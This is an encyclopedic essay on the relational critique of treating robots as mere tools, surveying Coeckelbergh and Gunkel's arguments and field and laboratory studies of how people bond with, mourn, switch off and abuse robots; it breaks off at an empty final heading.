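# The relational critique of treating robots as mere instruments

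## The tool view of robots and the question of moral standing

The relational critique of the tool view is a position in the ethics of technology. Its best-known defenders are Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, and David Gunkel, a communications scholar at Northern Illinois University. They argue that a robot's moral standing depends on how people encounter it and live with it, and that its being a machine does not settle the question. Their opponents answer that robots are tools which people make, own and switch off, and that someone who smashes a robot may wrong its owner but not the robot. Much of the dispute is about whether the way people respond to robots can show anything about what people owe them.

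### Technology as a means to an end

The view that robots are mere tools is part of a much broader view of technology. Its usual formulation comes from Martin Heidegger's *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954). Heidegger observed that everyone knows two answers to the question of what technology is: it is a means to an end, and it is a human activity. The answers belong together because people set ends, then make and use the means to reach them. He called this the instrumental and anthropological definition of technology. It applies to technology of any sophistication. A radar station is more complex than a weather vane, but people built both to get something done.

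Heidegger accepted that the instrumental definition of technology was correct, in that it picks out something pertinent, but denied that it reaches the essence of technology. He took that essence to be a way of revealing, by which he meant a way in which things come to show up for people. The Rhine, for example, shows up as a supply of water power once engineers have dammed it. Writers who quote him for the tool view are therefore borrowing a definition that he set out in order to move beyond it. The definition has nonetheless lasted as a description of common opinion. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg wrote in 1991 that the instrumentalist theory "offers the most widely accepted view of technology".

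The tool view, also called the instrumental theory or instrumentalism, is the claim that every technology, robots included, is *only* a means to human ends and has no moral standing of its own. The word "only" matters because being a means to human ends does not by itself rule out moral standing. A plough horse is a means to a farmer's ends, but few people would infer that nobody can wrong the horse. Gunkel, writing about healthcare robots, pointed out that on this theory the machines that will increasingly care for people are nothing more than tools.

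Writers on robots turn to Deborah Johnson's *Computer systems* (2006) for a version of the tool view that deals with computers. She argued that future computer systems, however independently, automatically and interactively they behave, will still be the direct or indirect products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions. Her simplest example is a landmine that explodes under a child years after the battle for which soldiers laid it. Nobody is operating the mine at that moment, but a designer made it to explode under pressure and soldiers chose the field. Her harder case is a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants worms in them and learns better methods as it goes, so that neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. She reached the same conclusion there, arguing that their ignorance only means that they were taking a risk.

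Johnson is named alongside supporters of the tool view, but she supports it less directly than this suggests. She was arguing about whether computers can act and bear responsibility. She also rejected the idea that they are neutral equipment, and called them "moral entities", because designers build aims into them and those aims change what people do. Her point about the human origins of computers does not by itself settle what anyone owes them.

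### Agents, patients and social robots

Moral philosophers distinguish moral agents from moral patients. A moral agent is an entity that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold responsible. A moral patient is an entity to which others can owe duties. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent.

Johnson's account of action requires an agent with mental states, including an intention to act; an outward, bodily event; a causal link from the mental states to the event; an effect in the world; and a patient whom the effect can harm or help. She held that computers can meet every condition except the one about mental states. In the landmine case, the patient is the child. The conditions leave open whether a computer could ever take the child's place as the one harmed by somebody else's action.

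In *2020*, an article for the MIT Press, Gunkel asks when, if ever, it would make sense to say that something is a robot's fault, and when a robot might be due some social standing or respect. The relational dispute is about standing, but fault had the larger literature for a long time. According to Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, the 2004 paper that Gunkel credits with launching the field of machine ethics defined the subject as how machines behave towards people and other machines, which excluded how people behave towards machines.

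Something has moral standing, or moral status, if it counts morally in its own right, so that others can wrong it. Someone who takes a hammer to a neighbour's car wrongs the neighbour, but most people would say that someone who takes a hammer to the neighbour's dog wrongs the dog as well. Authors often use "robot rights" for the whole topic, although rights are a strong form of standing and a robot might in principle have some weaker claim on people without having anything like human rights.

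The debate arose from social robots, which are designed to interact with people through social cues such as speech, gaze and expressed emotion. Sony's robot dog AIBO, on sale from 1999, is an early example. Harris recounts that by 2003 researchers were searching online AIBO forums for what people said about the dog, including about its moral standing. In an abstract for a conference at Aarhus University, Gunkel called the term "social robot" a kind of oxymoron because it joins two categories that people usually treat as opposites.

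The moral significance of calling a robot "social" is disputed. *Robot Rights?* (2020), a paper by opponents of robot rights, quotes Gunkel's contrast between the "seemingly cold and rather impersonal industrial robots" and social robots, which "share physical and emotional spaces with the user". Gunkel thought this difference made it reasonable to ask about the moral standing of social robots. His critics replied that social robots are machines, and so are as cold and impersonal as any other machine. This reply is about what the robots are, whereas Gunkel's contrast is about how people encounter them, so it counts against him only if a thing's moral standing depends on what it is.

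Attention to social robots also brought the debate closer to the present. Darling (2015), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, remarked that most talk of robot rights is set in a science-fiction future where machines have become "just like us". She contrasts this with the novel behind the film *Blade Runner*, in which the main character falls in love with an android that only pretends to return his feelings. Such attachment does not require a machine that feels. The critical paper *Robot Rights?* credits Gunkel with never resorting to invented futures full of sentient machines.

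### Standing from properties

Philosophers who ask whether some creature has moral standing usually begin with what the creature is like. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, called this the "standard" approach, and its common name in the debate is the properties approach. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, set it out as an inference, following Coeckelbergh's book of 2012:

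1. Anything that has a certain property, P, thereby has a certain moral status, S: P is sufficient for S.
2. This particular entity, E, has P.
3. So E has S.

The first line is a moral premise and the second is a factual one. Suppose P is sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, on which Peter Singer based the case for animals in 1975. Pigs are sentient, so pigs have moral standing. The inference is the same whether the pig lives in a factory or in someone's kitchen. Other candidates for P are consciousness, rationality and membership of the human species, and the choice among them affects which beings have moral standing. Whichever property is chosen, we have to find out what a thing is before we know how to treat it.

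Since the premise is only that P is sufficient for standing, the inference can show that a robot has standing but never that it lacks standing. If sentience suffices for standing and a robot is not sentient, the robot might still have standing on some other ground. Excluding robots requires a stronger premise, that nothing *without* P has standing. People who argue against robots in this way generally rely on such a premise, whether or not they write it down. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), in its overview of the literature, cites a 2024 example in which Moosavi argues that intelligent machines will not become moral patients under existing criteria, because machine learning brings them no closer to having "a good of one's own". This argument works only if having such a good is necessary for being a moral patient.

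One could hold a mild relational view, on which either sentience or certain relationships are enough for moral standing. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel go further, doubting that anyone can establish which property matters or which entities have it. They think that people first decide who counts and then find the qualifying properties.

### Where the tool view and the properties approach part

The two positions lead to the same conclusion about the robots now in use. In *Do zombie robots have rights?*, an early conference paper, Coeckelbergh accepted that current robots do not meet the criteria of existing theories, such as consciousness and sentience, and that this was unlikely to change in the foreseeable future. He expected at most "robot zombies", which imitate consciousness and emotion. Because the two positions agree about current robots, "it's only a tool" and "it doesn't feel anything" can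 sound like the same objection.

The tool view and the properties approach lead to different conclusions about a robot that can feel. If sentience suffices for moral standing, a sentient robot has standing, whatever purpose its makers had in mind. On the tool view, it is still technology and has none. People were making property-based arguments for robots, which conflict with the tool view, well before the relational critique appeared, and Harris collects examples. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1964 that the "civil rights of robots" might become a real problem faster than anyone expected, and he had in mind robots that would insist they were conscious. The American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots, founded in 1999, exists to secure the rights of artificially created *sentient* beings. In a survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 70% of members supported human rights for robots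 that think and feel like human beings and pose no threat to them. More recently, Jeff Sebo, in a 2025 book that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh discuss, based a case for AI welfare on the capacity for sentience, or even a high enough probability of it.

Some people base the tool view on the properties approach, reasoning that robots are mere tools because they feel nothing. In this form, the view is a provisional finding about the machines built so far, and a new kind of machine could overturn it. The view can also be held independently, as a claim about technology as such, in which case no discovery about what happens inside a robot could refute it. Authors do not always make clear which version they mean, although the two call for quite different objections.

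Gunkel (2019), in a set of lecture slides, separated the question of whether robots *can* have rights from the question of whether they *should*. The distinction draws on David Hume's point, now known as the is–ought gap, that statements of fact alone do not entail statements of what ought to be done. If the two questions are independent, there are four possible positions. Gunkel put the instrumental theory under the most restrictive, that robots cannot and should not have rights. Another position is that robots could have rights but should not, which is close to what the computer scientist Joanna Bryson has argued.

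Coeckelbergh and Gunkel therefore have to show both that classifying a robot as technology does not settle whether it has moral standing, and that moral standing need not depend on a property such as sentience. Neither claim establishes the other. Their opponents also need more than one argument. Proof that a robot has no feelings would refute those who expect conscious machines, but not Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, who already accept that the robots of their day have none.

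### How the debate developed

The relational idea entered the literature on machines through at least two works in 2006. Harris dates Gunkel's first treatment of the subject to an article from that year, which became the last chapter of Gunkel's 2007 book *Thinking Otherwise*. The philosopher Johnny Søraker also published "A Relational Theory of Moral Status" in 2006, inspired by what he described as an East Asian view of the world as made up of relationships that constitute one another. He argued that information technology ought to have moral status in very special circumstances. Few people cited him. Coeckelbergh took up similar themes in 2009, and his 2010 paper seems to have introduced the label "social-relational". He and Søraker worked in the same philosophy department at Twente in those years but didn't cite each other on the topic. Harris thinks at least one of them probably influenced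 the other.

Gunkel's *The Machine Question* and Coeckelbergh's *Growing Moral Relations* followed in 2012. The two men had evidently been working separately, since Gunkel's book refers to Coeckelbergh on only one page. They reviewed each other's books the next year, with Gunkel calling Coeckelbergh's "a real game changer", and in 2014 they wrote a joint paper on animals. Gunkel's *Robot Rights*, which Harris describes as the first book solely on its subject, came out in 2018 and mentions Coeckelbergh 40 times. Harris also searched the full text of about 270 publications on the moral consideration of artificial entities. Excluding each man's own work, 28.5% mentioned Gunkel and 24.6% mentioned Coeckelbergh, which suggests that many other authors felt they had to address the relational position, if only to reject it.

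Rejections soon followed, including *Robot Rights?* in 2020 and articles by Vincent Müller and Henrik Skaug Sætra in 2021. In 2023, Gunkel completed his trilogy with *Person, Thing, Robot*, which attacks the division of the world into persons and things on which Western law and moral philosophy have long relied. That year, Coeckelbergh argued that people partly create moral status by declaring it.

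In their joint 2025 chapter, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh restate their shared position and acknowledge that they reach it differently. Gunkel starts from the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas's idea of the other. Coeckelbergh, who says less about the standing of machines themselves, asks what has to be in place (social relations, a language, certain technologies) before anyone can ascribe moral status to anything. Both also concede that work on the subject has stayed largely within moral theory, and they call for empirical studies of how people decide who or what has standing.

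## Reports of how people treat robots outside the laboratory

Long before Gunkel and Coeckelbergh called for empirical studies of moral standing, reporters and fieldworkers were describing people who named their robots, worried about them and mourned them. Relational authors took these descriptions as signs that people already relate to some robots as more than tools. Such reports can show that attachment occurs without an experimenter prompting it, and can describe what part the robot played. They seldom show how common attachment is, because newspapers rarely cover people who feel nothing for their robots. A person can also be fond of a robot without believing that it can be wronged.

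### Soldiers and bomb-disposal robots

The best-known stories come from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where bomb-disposal teams sent remote-controlled robots to inspect and disarm roadside bombs. *Bots on the Ground*, Joel Garreau's 2007 article for the Washington Post, collects several of them from soldiers and engineers. One team promoted its robot to staff sergeant and awarded it three "purple hearts", named after the American medal for soldiers wounded in action. Ted Bogosh, who had run a robot repair shop near Baghdad, remembered a technician who brought in the remains of a robot in a small box. The technician, who had named the robot Scooby-Doo, was visibly upset and wanted that robot back rather than a new one.

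These were not social robots. Garreau remarked that soldiers bonded with them although the designers had made no attempt to build in emotional cues.

Garreau's article opens with a live test of a mine-clearing robot in Arizona. Mark Tilden, a robotics physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had built a five-foot machine, modelled on a stick insect, that cleared mines by stepping on them. It lost a leg at each mine and kept going until it was dragging itself forward on the last one. Tilden was delighted, but the army colonel in command stopped the test and called it inhumane. The only source is Tilden, and Garreau neither names the colonel nor quotes him directly. Even if Tilden's account is accurate, the colonel may have meant that the test was cruel to the robot, which would make it a moral patient in his eyes, or only that he could not bear to watch. Garreau writes that the colonel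 could not stand the pathos of the sight, which suggests the second.

Repetition has made these stories look like more evidence than they are. Armed Forces Journal's *Robots on the battlefield* (2007) reported honorary promotions and medals six months after Garreau did. P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009), a book on military robotics, presents Scooby-Doo, presumably the same robot as in the earlier account, as one of the first robots "killed".

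Julie Carpenter's interviews are more systematic. For *The Quiet Professional*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, Carpenter (2013) individually interviewed 23 members of American military bomb-disposal teams. All of them defined a robot as a tool, a machine or a mechanical system. Many also described it as something else, and Carpenter sorted these descriptions into three roles: an extension of the operator, a mascot or animal, and a humanlike other. One sergeant called the robot an extension of his hands. A man she calls Wade named his robot Fido and looked after it as carefully as he did his team, partly because he would have to approach the bomb himself if anything happened to the robot.

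The differences between these roles matter because the relational argument depends on people meeting the robot as an other. An operator who feels he has lost part of himself is not mourning somebody else, and one who has lost his protection against bombs has reason to be upset whatever he thinks of robots.

The interviewees' feelings were also mixed, often within a single answer. Jed, a Navy team leader, said a destroyed robot had given its life to save him, then called it just a machine, and then a "poor little fella". Ben, an Air Force sergeant, described a sense of loss, but nowhere near what he would feel for a wounded friend. He laughed about a sign that appeared at the base after a colleague's robot blew up, written as if by the robot and asking the colleague why he had killed it. Another man thought any feeling operators had towards their robots was mostly anger, because the radio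 link kept failing and the machines would start spinning in circles. Carpenter concluded that when operators treated robots as living things, they generally did so knowingly and playfully, with limited emotional investment. She reported that they clearly said the robots did not merit humanlike treatment.

Carpenter also asked the operators whether danger to a robot had ever affected their decisions, and they said it had not. Brady, an Army sergeant, had named his robot Elly and coaxed her along with "C'mon honey" while working the controls, but he would still rather lose her than put a person in a bomb suit. He did not expect to miss any particular robot, since the team had spares, but he would have been sorry to waste the months he had spent learning one machine's quirks. The operators were describing themselves and may have understated their attachment, since, as a former warrant officer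 told Garreau, nobody in the profession likes to show weakness. Carpenter also warned that her sample was small and that her findings might not hold for other bomb-disposal personnel.

Accounts of her work tended to leave out those cautions. *The Professor of Robot Love*, an interview with her by the Center for the Study of the Drone, opens with the claim that soldiers fall in love with their robots and hold funerals for them. Treating the military cases as proof that soldiers regard robots as moral patients relies more on this version than on what most of her 23 interviewees said.

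### Robots in the home

Sherry Turkle, who founded MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self, spent years observing and interviewing children and older people with robotic toys and companions, including the Furby and Sony's AIBO. Children told her that such machines were "sort of alive". In *Alone Together* (2011), she used the term "robotic moment" for people's readiness to accept robots as companions, and even confidants, without minding much whether the machines understand anything. This readiness does not depend on any advance in robotics.

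Relational authors can cite this readiness as evidence that people do not check a robot's inner properties before responding to it. The same readiness alarmed Turkle, who thought people were settling for a performance of friendship. In her fieldwork, she recorded in detail what particular people said and did, but these observations alone do not justify either her alarm or the relational authors' more welcoming attitude.

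The Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner, is a useful comparison because nobody designed it to be company. *The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) summarises a study in which Sung and colleagues followed 30 households with a Roomba for six months. Families named it, saw a personality in its behaviour and cleared clutter out of its way. One family put up barriers to steer it towards lost earrings under the furniture, so affection evidently did not stop people from using it as a tool. Clearing the floor could be consideration for the robot, or just what anyone does with a cleaner that keeps getting stuck.

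In 2021, Zhao and McEwen placed a reading robot with 20 families who had a child aged three to six. Four years later they interviewed 19 of those families, and 18 still had the robot, although the children had outgrown its lessons. Some parents and children spoke of it as a member of the household. Others had found new uses for it, such as playing music, and some parents admitted that they had kept it more for themselves than for the children, as a reminder of bedtime stories. A family may keep an ordinary object, such as a child's first shoes, for the same reason. The families in the study had volunteered to take in a robot, so the result is no guide to what other households would do.

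Attachment to robots does not always form or last. Zhao and McEwen also review a field study in which researchers put a small humanoid robot in a playroom for toddlers. After about two months, it was no longer the centre of attention and some children ignored it. A one-week home study, *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), found that some children became very close to a robot within days, while others formed a weaker connection.

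The most famous case involving household robots is the funerals for AIBO robot dogs in Japan. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), citing a 2015 press report, relates that owners held mourning ceremonies after repair services for the dogs ended. Japanese temples and shrines also hold services for worn-out sewing needles and old dolls, so the ceremonies alone don't establish that owners thought the dogs had been alive, were owed anything, or belonged in a different class from other cherished things. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) describes an interview study in which Kamino and colleagues found that owners often called a robot's repair "treatment" or "hospitalization", and that companies had begun to offer progress reports during the repair and a funeral if it failed.

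### When the maker ends support

An AIBO could keep working after Sony stopped repairing it, until something broke. Many newer companion robots rely on a company's servers and stop working if it shuts down. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) points out that this loss has no biological counterpart, since it reaches every user at once, without a preceding illness or any chance of a reunion. Its summary of earlier work, which covers both changes to AI software and the failure of physical robots, describes the resulting grief as comparable to bereavement.

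Researchers have most closely examined the case of Moxie, a foot-tall robot with large green eyes that Embodied sold to help children practise social skills. Moxie had reached tens of thousands of American families by the time Embodied ran out of money and announced, at the end of 2024, that it would shut down. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* reported that some parents offered to pay much higher subscription fees and others asked the company to release the technology. CCCB Lab's essay *Technogrief* describes a video in which a father explains the shutdown to his daughter and tells her to play with her Moxie as much as she can. These are press reports and a single anecdote, though the distress in the video is hard to doubt.

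How many children reacted like that is unknown. For *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) searched TikTok, YouTube and Instagram for videos of the shutdown. Among 280 results, they found 11 different videos that were about it, and chose four that showed children in distress. They showed these to 72 adults in the United States, recruited online as onlookers rather than as Moxie owners. Asked who was responsible for the children's suffering, the adults most often named the company, but also parents, developers and the government. They split almost evenly on whether the service should have to continue. One was appalled that someone had programmed a companion to "more or less simulate death".

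None of this required the respondents to think that the robot had been wronged. Yang and colleagues had asked about the children's suffering, and the answers were about what adults owe to children. A company's duty to keep Moxie running for a child's sake would be an indirect duty, which concerns the robot but is owed to a person. A defender of the tool view can accept such a duty. In *Rip Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) examined the company's announcements and users' online posts. They also complained on behalf of people, saying that the company had left parents to deal with the technical problems and the children's feelings.

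Online mourning is weak evidence of what people believe about robots. For *Death of a Robot*, Carter and colleagues (2020) collected Twitter reactions to the end of three robots, including the Mars rover Opportunity, and to other losses. They removed the identifying details and asked participants whether each message was about a person, an animal, a robot or another object. Participants thought most of the messages were about humans. People therefore use much the same words for robots as for the dead, but they may be following familiar conventions for writing about a death. Manufacturers sometimes supply these conventions themselves. The home robot Jibo, for example, delivered a farewell speech before its servers were shut down, quoted in *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020).

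Taking a robot away can also do some good. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026) reports a trial with autistic children who already had a robot called Qrobot at home. The researchers randomly assigned families either to keep using it or to put it out of sight and reach for 56 days. *Beyond Usability* (2026), which makes the same kind of comparison, found that children who kept the robot were less anxious but also less interested in other people than those whose families withdrew it. Parents rated social motivation at 30.2 on average for the children who kept the robot and 37.2 for the others, though the two groups had similar scores at the start. One mother said that when guests came, her son went off to play with the robot. The parents knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their ratings. Still, the boy's preference for the robot over the guests is the kind of social response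 that interests relational authors, and his mother regards it as a problem.

### Violence against robots in public

Brščić and colleagues (2015) ran a humanoid robot in a Japanese shopping centre and found that children blocked its path, and sometimes hit and kicked it, especially when no parent was nearby. In response, they programmed the robot to move towards adults when it was at risk.

In a follow-up study, Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 children aged five to nine just after they had mistreated the robot. Most of the children saw it as humanlike, and about half believed that it could perceive what they were doing. Curiosity about how it would react was a common motive. The violence is therefore poor evidence that children hold the tool view. It is also awkward for the relational side, because someone can respond to a robot as an other and kick it for that very reason. Children also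 bully their classmates, and nobody concludes that the classmates lack moral standing. If cruelty does not count against standing in that case, relational authors need to explain why affection for robots should count in favour of it.

The destruction of hitchBOT drew both kinds of response. The robot, which could talk but could not move by itself, hitchhiked across several countries until vandals wrecked it in Philadelphia in 2015. Oberlender and Erel summarise an analysis of the public reaction, which found intense distress, widespread moral condemnation, and words such as "killing" and "murdered". This reaction is closer to a claim that someone wronged a robot than anything Carpenter's operators said. But the vandals had also destroyed other people's property and ended a journey that many had enjoyed following, which would have been wrong even if hitchBOT had been an ordinary object.

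## Experiments on empathy and social responses to robots

Field reports describe how particular people treated particular robots, but they seldom show why. Experimenters can find out by changing one thing at a time, for instance by having the same robot cry out in front of some participants and stay silent in front of others. They have timed how long people hesitate, recorded brain activity and interviewed children, though these methods may not all measure how much people care about robots.

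The results may reflect an automatic reaction, a belief about the robot's mind, or a judgement that the robot can be wronged. Someone who winces when a robot falls downstairs is having an automatic reaction, and might wince just as much at a film. The belief that the robot is in pain is a factual claim, which could be mistaken. It does not by itself imply the moral claim that someone has wronged the robot. An angler, for example, may accept that fish feel pain and still see nothing wrong with fishing.

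### The media equation

Much of this research goes back to Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people respond to computers and television much as they respond to other people. They offered an evolutionary explanation. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved in a richly social way was a living creature, usually a human, so people developed quick, automatic responses to social cues such as praise, and they now apply these responses to machines. Reeves and Nass distinguished this from anthropomorphism, which they took to involve a conscious belief that a thing has human qualities. On their view, someone can be polite to a computer while knowing that it has no feelings.

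The politeness experiment dates from 1994, and Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes it in detail to repeat it. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".) A computer presented students with 20 facts about American culture, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Some students rated the session on that computer, and others on an identical one in the next room. The average score was 5.6 on the computer that had taught them and 4.5 on the other. People usually give kinder feedback to someone's face than to a third party, and the students seemed to extend this courtesy to the computer. The experimenters had kept it as impersonal as they could, without a face or a voice, and it never called itself "I". But each group had only ten students.

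When Heyselaar ran the same procedure with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, the average was 5.7 on both computers. Heyselaar suggests that people stop treating a technology socially once they are used to it, whereas in the early 1990s hardly anyone had seen a computer behave socially. Participants may instead have assumed that the two computers were connected and been polite on both. The original difference could also have been due to chance, since so few people took part in 1994. Unless participants were being polite to both machines, the result counts against Reeves and Nass's claim that everybody responds this way, whatever their experience.

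People may still respond socially to robots, which have bodies and often faces and voices, even if they no longer respond that way to desktop computers. Studies of other machines have had mixed results. Heyselaar cites one from 2016 in which people responded socially to a lost robot asking for help, and one from 2021 in which robots produced no such effect. If novelty explains the difference, many laboratory studies of robots have a problem, because their participants meet an unfamiliar machine for only a few minutes.

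### Switching a robot off

People switch off machines without hesitation, so reluctance to switch off a robot might show that they see it as more than a machine. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* with the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. Each participant spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with the robot as a partner. It gave some participants good advice and others bad advice, and either asked politely to make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn. Participants had read beforehand that switching the robot off would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the experimenter told them to do it, the robot pleaded to stay on, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial that switched it off.

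All 38 participants in the final analysis switched their robot off. Those with a clever and agreeable robot took 34.5 seconds on average, and those with an unhelpful and pushy one took 11.8. Bartneck and colleagues inferred that the clever, agreeable robot had seemed more alive, because switching off a robot would not matter to someone who saw it as a mere machine. But they report no questionnaire results on whether the robot seemed alive, so the inference rests on the hesitation alone. People may also have waited because they were enjoying the robot's company, or because they did not like wiping something that worked well. Only eight people had the clever, agreeable robot, and the researchers urged great care with the results.

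Every robot in that experiment pleaded, so the experiment could not show whether pleading made a difference. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) compared a robot that objected with one that kept quiet. The 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot chatted with some participants, claiming that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself, and only recorded the answers of others. A voice over a loudspeaker then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot responded "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared.

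Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Among those who switched it off, the plea raised the average delay from 4.7 to 10 seconds. Chattiness had no significant effect on whether people switched the robot off. The delay was longest, 14.4 seconds on average, when a robot that had been businesslike throughout objected, compared with 6.2 seconds when a chatty one did. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had formed of the robot. If so, hesitation can reflect surprise as well as attachment, which makes the delays in the 2007 experiment harder to interpret.

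Participants who left the robot on gave different reasons. One woman explained that Nao had said he did not want to be switched off, and another felt sorry for him because he was scared. Others wondered whether the robot would keep talking to them, or worried about doing something wrong with the equipment. Some pointed out that they had been free to choose. Leaving a robot on because it asked is at least close to judging that one ought to respect its wishes, but curiosity, worry about making a mistake, and having a free choice need not involve any concern for the robot. Of the 43 participants who heard the plea, 30 switched the robot off.

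Horstmann and colleagues did not compare the robot with a human, and could hardly have done so. They say the nearest human equivalents to switching off a robot are killing someone and putting someone to sleep.

### Hurting and destroying robots

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments offer a better comparison with people. Milgram told participants to give a learner an electric shock for every mistake, increasing the voltage each time. The learner was an actor who received no shocks but pretended to be in growing pain. In *Exploring the abuse of robots*, Bartneck and Hu (2008) copied one version of the experiment as closely as they could, with a robot in the actor's place. The robot shook its arms harder as the voltage rose, begged the participant to stop and complained that its circuits could not handle the voltage. All 20 participants went to the maximum of 450 volts. In Milgram's version,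 40% did, and the average final shock was 315 volts.

Bartneck and Hu concluded that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing other people. The difference is large, but they took the human figures from Milgram's published results and did not run their own trials with a person in the robot's place. Their participants also showed compassion for the robot and carried on because the experimenter urged them to. Obedience under this kind of pressure is weak evidence of what people think is right, since the 40% of Milgram's participants who gave a man the maximum shock presumably still believed that a man could be wronged.

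Refusal doesn't reliably show what participants believe either. Bartneck and Hu describe an experiment in which Mel Slater and colleagues used a virtual character as the learner, and the participants knew that nobody was receiving shocks. Of the 23 who could see the character, 17 continued to the maximum and six stopped earlier.

Bartneck and Hu then gave 25 design students a hammer and told them to kill a robot. The robots were cheap crawling machines that moved towards light, and the experimenters had adjusted a sensor on some of them to make them worse at it. Each participant guided a robot with a flashlight for three minutes, after which a computer reported that it had not become intelligent enough. The experimenter said that the robot had to die at once or it would pass on its genes to the next generation. According to Horstmann and colleagues, every participant complied. The less capable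 robots received about three times as many blows as the others.

Bartneck and Hu speculated that people hesitated more to hit the capable robots because those robots seemed "sort of alive". But they acknowledged that a participant who wanted to spare a robot suffering might finish it off with a single hard strike, and that people might simply be more careful with a machine that looks expensive. They had also planned to measure hesitation, but a camera fault left two thirds of the sessions without sound. The participants' remarks are more revealing than the number of blows. One said that the robot was innocent and another that "This is inhumane!" In the few usable recordings, almost everyone giggled or laughed during the killing. Bartneck and Hu compared this to the nervous laughter of one of Milgram's participants, though people may also have laughed simply because they found it funny to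 hit a toy with a hammer.

Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, showed participants 16 clips of violence and abuse, directed at either a human or a robot, and asked how morally acceptable each action was. They found no significant difference between the human and robot versions. This is surprising after the 450-volt result, and it suggests that people who are only watching may condemn what they would do to a robot themselves under instruction. It does not show that participants thought the robot had been wronged, since someone can condemn an attack on a robot because it is needlessly vicious or because it reflects badly on the attacker.

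### Empathy for robots in pain

Other experimenters have looked for signs of empathy in the body and brain. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2012) showed people one video of a person treating Pleo, a toy dinosaur robot, kindly and another of a person torturing it. According to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, 40 people watched the videos, and Pleo purred and babbled when the person was affectionate but made crying and choking noises when abused. The torture video raised viewers' physiological arousal, and after it they reported more negative feelings, fewer positive ones, and concern for the robot.

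Some of the viewers had interacted with Pleo for ten minutes beforehand and others had never seen it, but this made no difference to how upset they were. If concern for a robot grew out of a relationship with it, one might have expected those who had met Pleo to be more upset. Ten minutes is little time to form a relationship, but in this experiment seeing and hearing the abuse was evidently enough to upset viewers.

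Nature World News (2013) reported that members of the same group then scanned the brains of 14 people while showing them videos of a human, a robot and an inanimate object. Horstmann and colleagues summarise the finding as similar activity in limbic areas, which are involved in emotion, whether the victim was a human or Pleo. In *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015) discuss what appears to be the same study and emphasise that right limbic activity was stronger for violence against a human. The summaries are compatible, since the same areas can respond to violence against both but respond more strongly when the victim is human.

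Suzuki and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They showed 15 students photographs of a human or robot hand in everyday accidents, such as a knife cutting a finger, and matching harmless photographs in which the blade was a little way from the hand. Between 350 and 500 milliseconds after a picture appeared, painful scenes produced a stronger response than harmless ones for human hands but not for robot hands. Between 500 and 650 milliseconds, they did so for both. The students later rated the painful scenes as showing more pain than the harmless ones, and this gap was wider for human hands.

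The researchers concluded that people can attribute humanity to robots and feel their pain, which is more than the recordings support. The early contrast between human and robot hands was only marginally significant when they tested it directly. The later similarity is just as uncertain, because 15 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The task also led participants to look for signs of pain in robots. To keep them attentive, the experimenters regularly asked them to classify a picture as painful or not painful, and the pictures included robot hands. Earlier research cited by Suzuki and colleagues had found that the later part of the brain's response weakens when people are not attending to pain. That later response may show only that participants recognised a picture of an injury, not that they felt for the robot or believed it was hurt.

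The robot hand was also shaped like a human one, and Suzuki and colleagues wanted the test repeated with a hand that had no fingers. Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, similarly criticize the limited range of pictures in earlier brain studies. They recruited 63 people to help choose photographs in which a robot's pain was subtle, then used a wide variety of human and robot faces in a brain-imaging experiment with 39 adults. More varied pictures can show whether a response depends on one particular robot's looks, but the experiment still measures brain activity rather than moral opinion.

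A robot's cries seem to account for much of the effect. For a doctoral thesis at Radboud University, Marieke Wieringa gave people a choice between doing a boring task and shaking a robot. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* reports that most of them readily shook a silent robot but chose the boring task once the robot made pitiful sounds. That choice is stronger evidence of discomfort than a questionnaire answer. The participants may have thought that the robot was suffering, or they may have found the noise unpleasant, as one might with a crying doll. Heise's *Study* quotes Wieringa as saying that people feel guiltier about treating a robot badly if it can "pretend to feel emotional pain".

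Guilt is closer to a moral judgement than arousal is, but people can feel guilty without thinking that they have done anything wrong. They can also step in to help a robot without changing their opinion of it. IEEE Spectrum reported an experiment in which people saw someone abuse a small robot called Cozmo while other robots looked on. Some told the abuser to stop or said "You hurt its feelings". Participants were more likely to intervene when the other robots seemed sad, but surveys showed no matching change in how they perceived the robots.

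### Robovie in the closet

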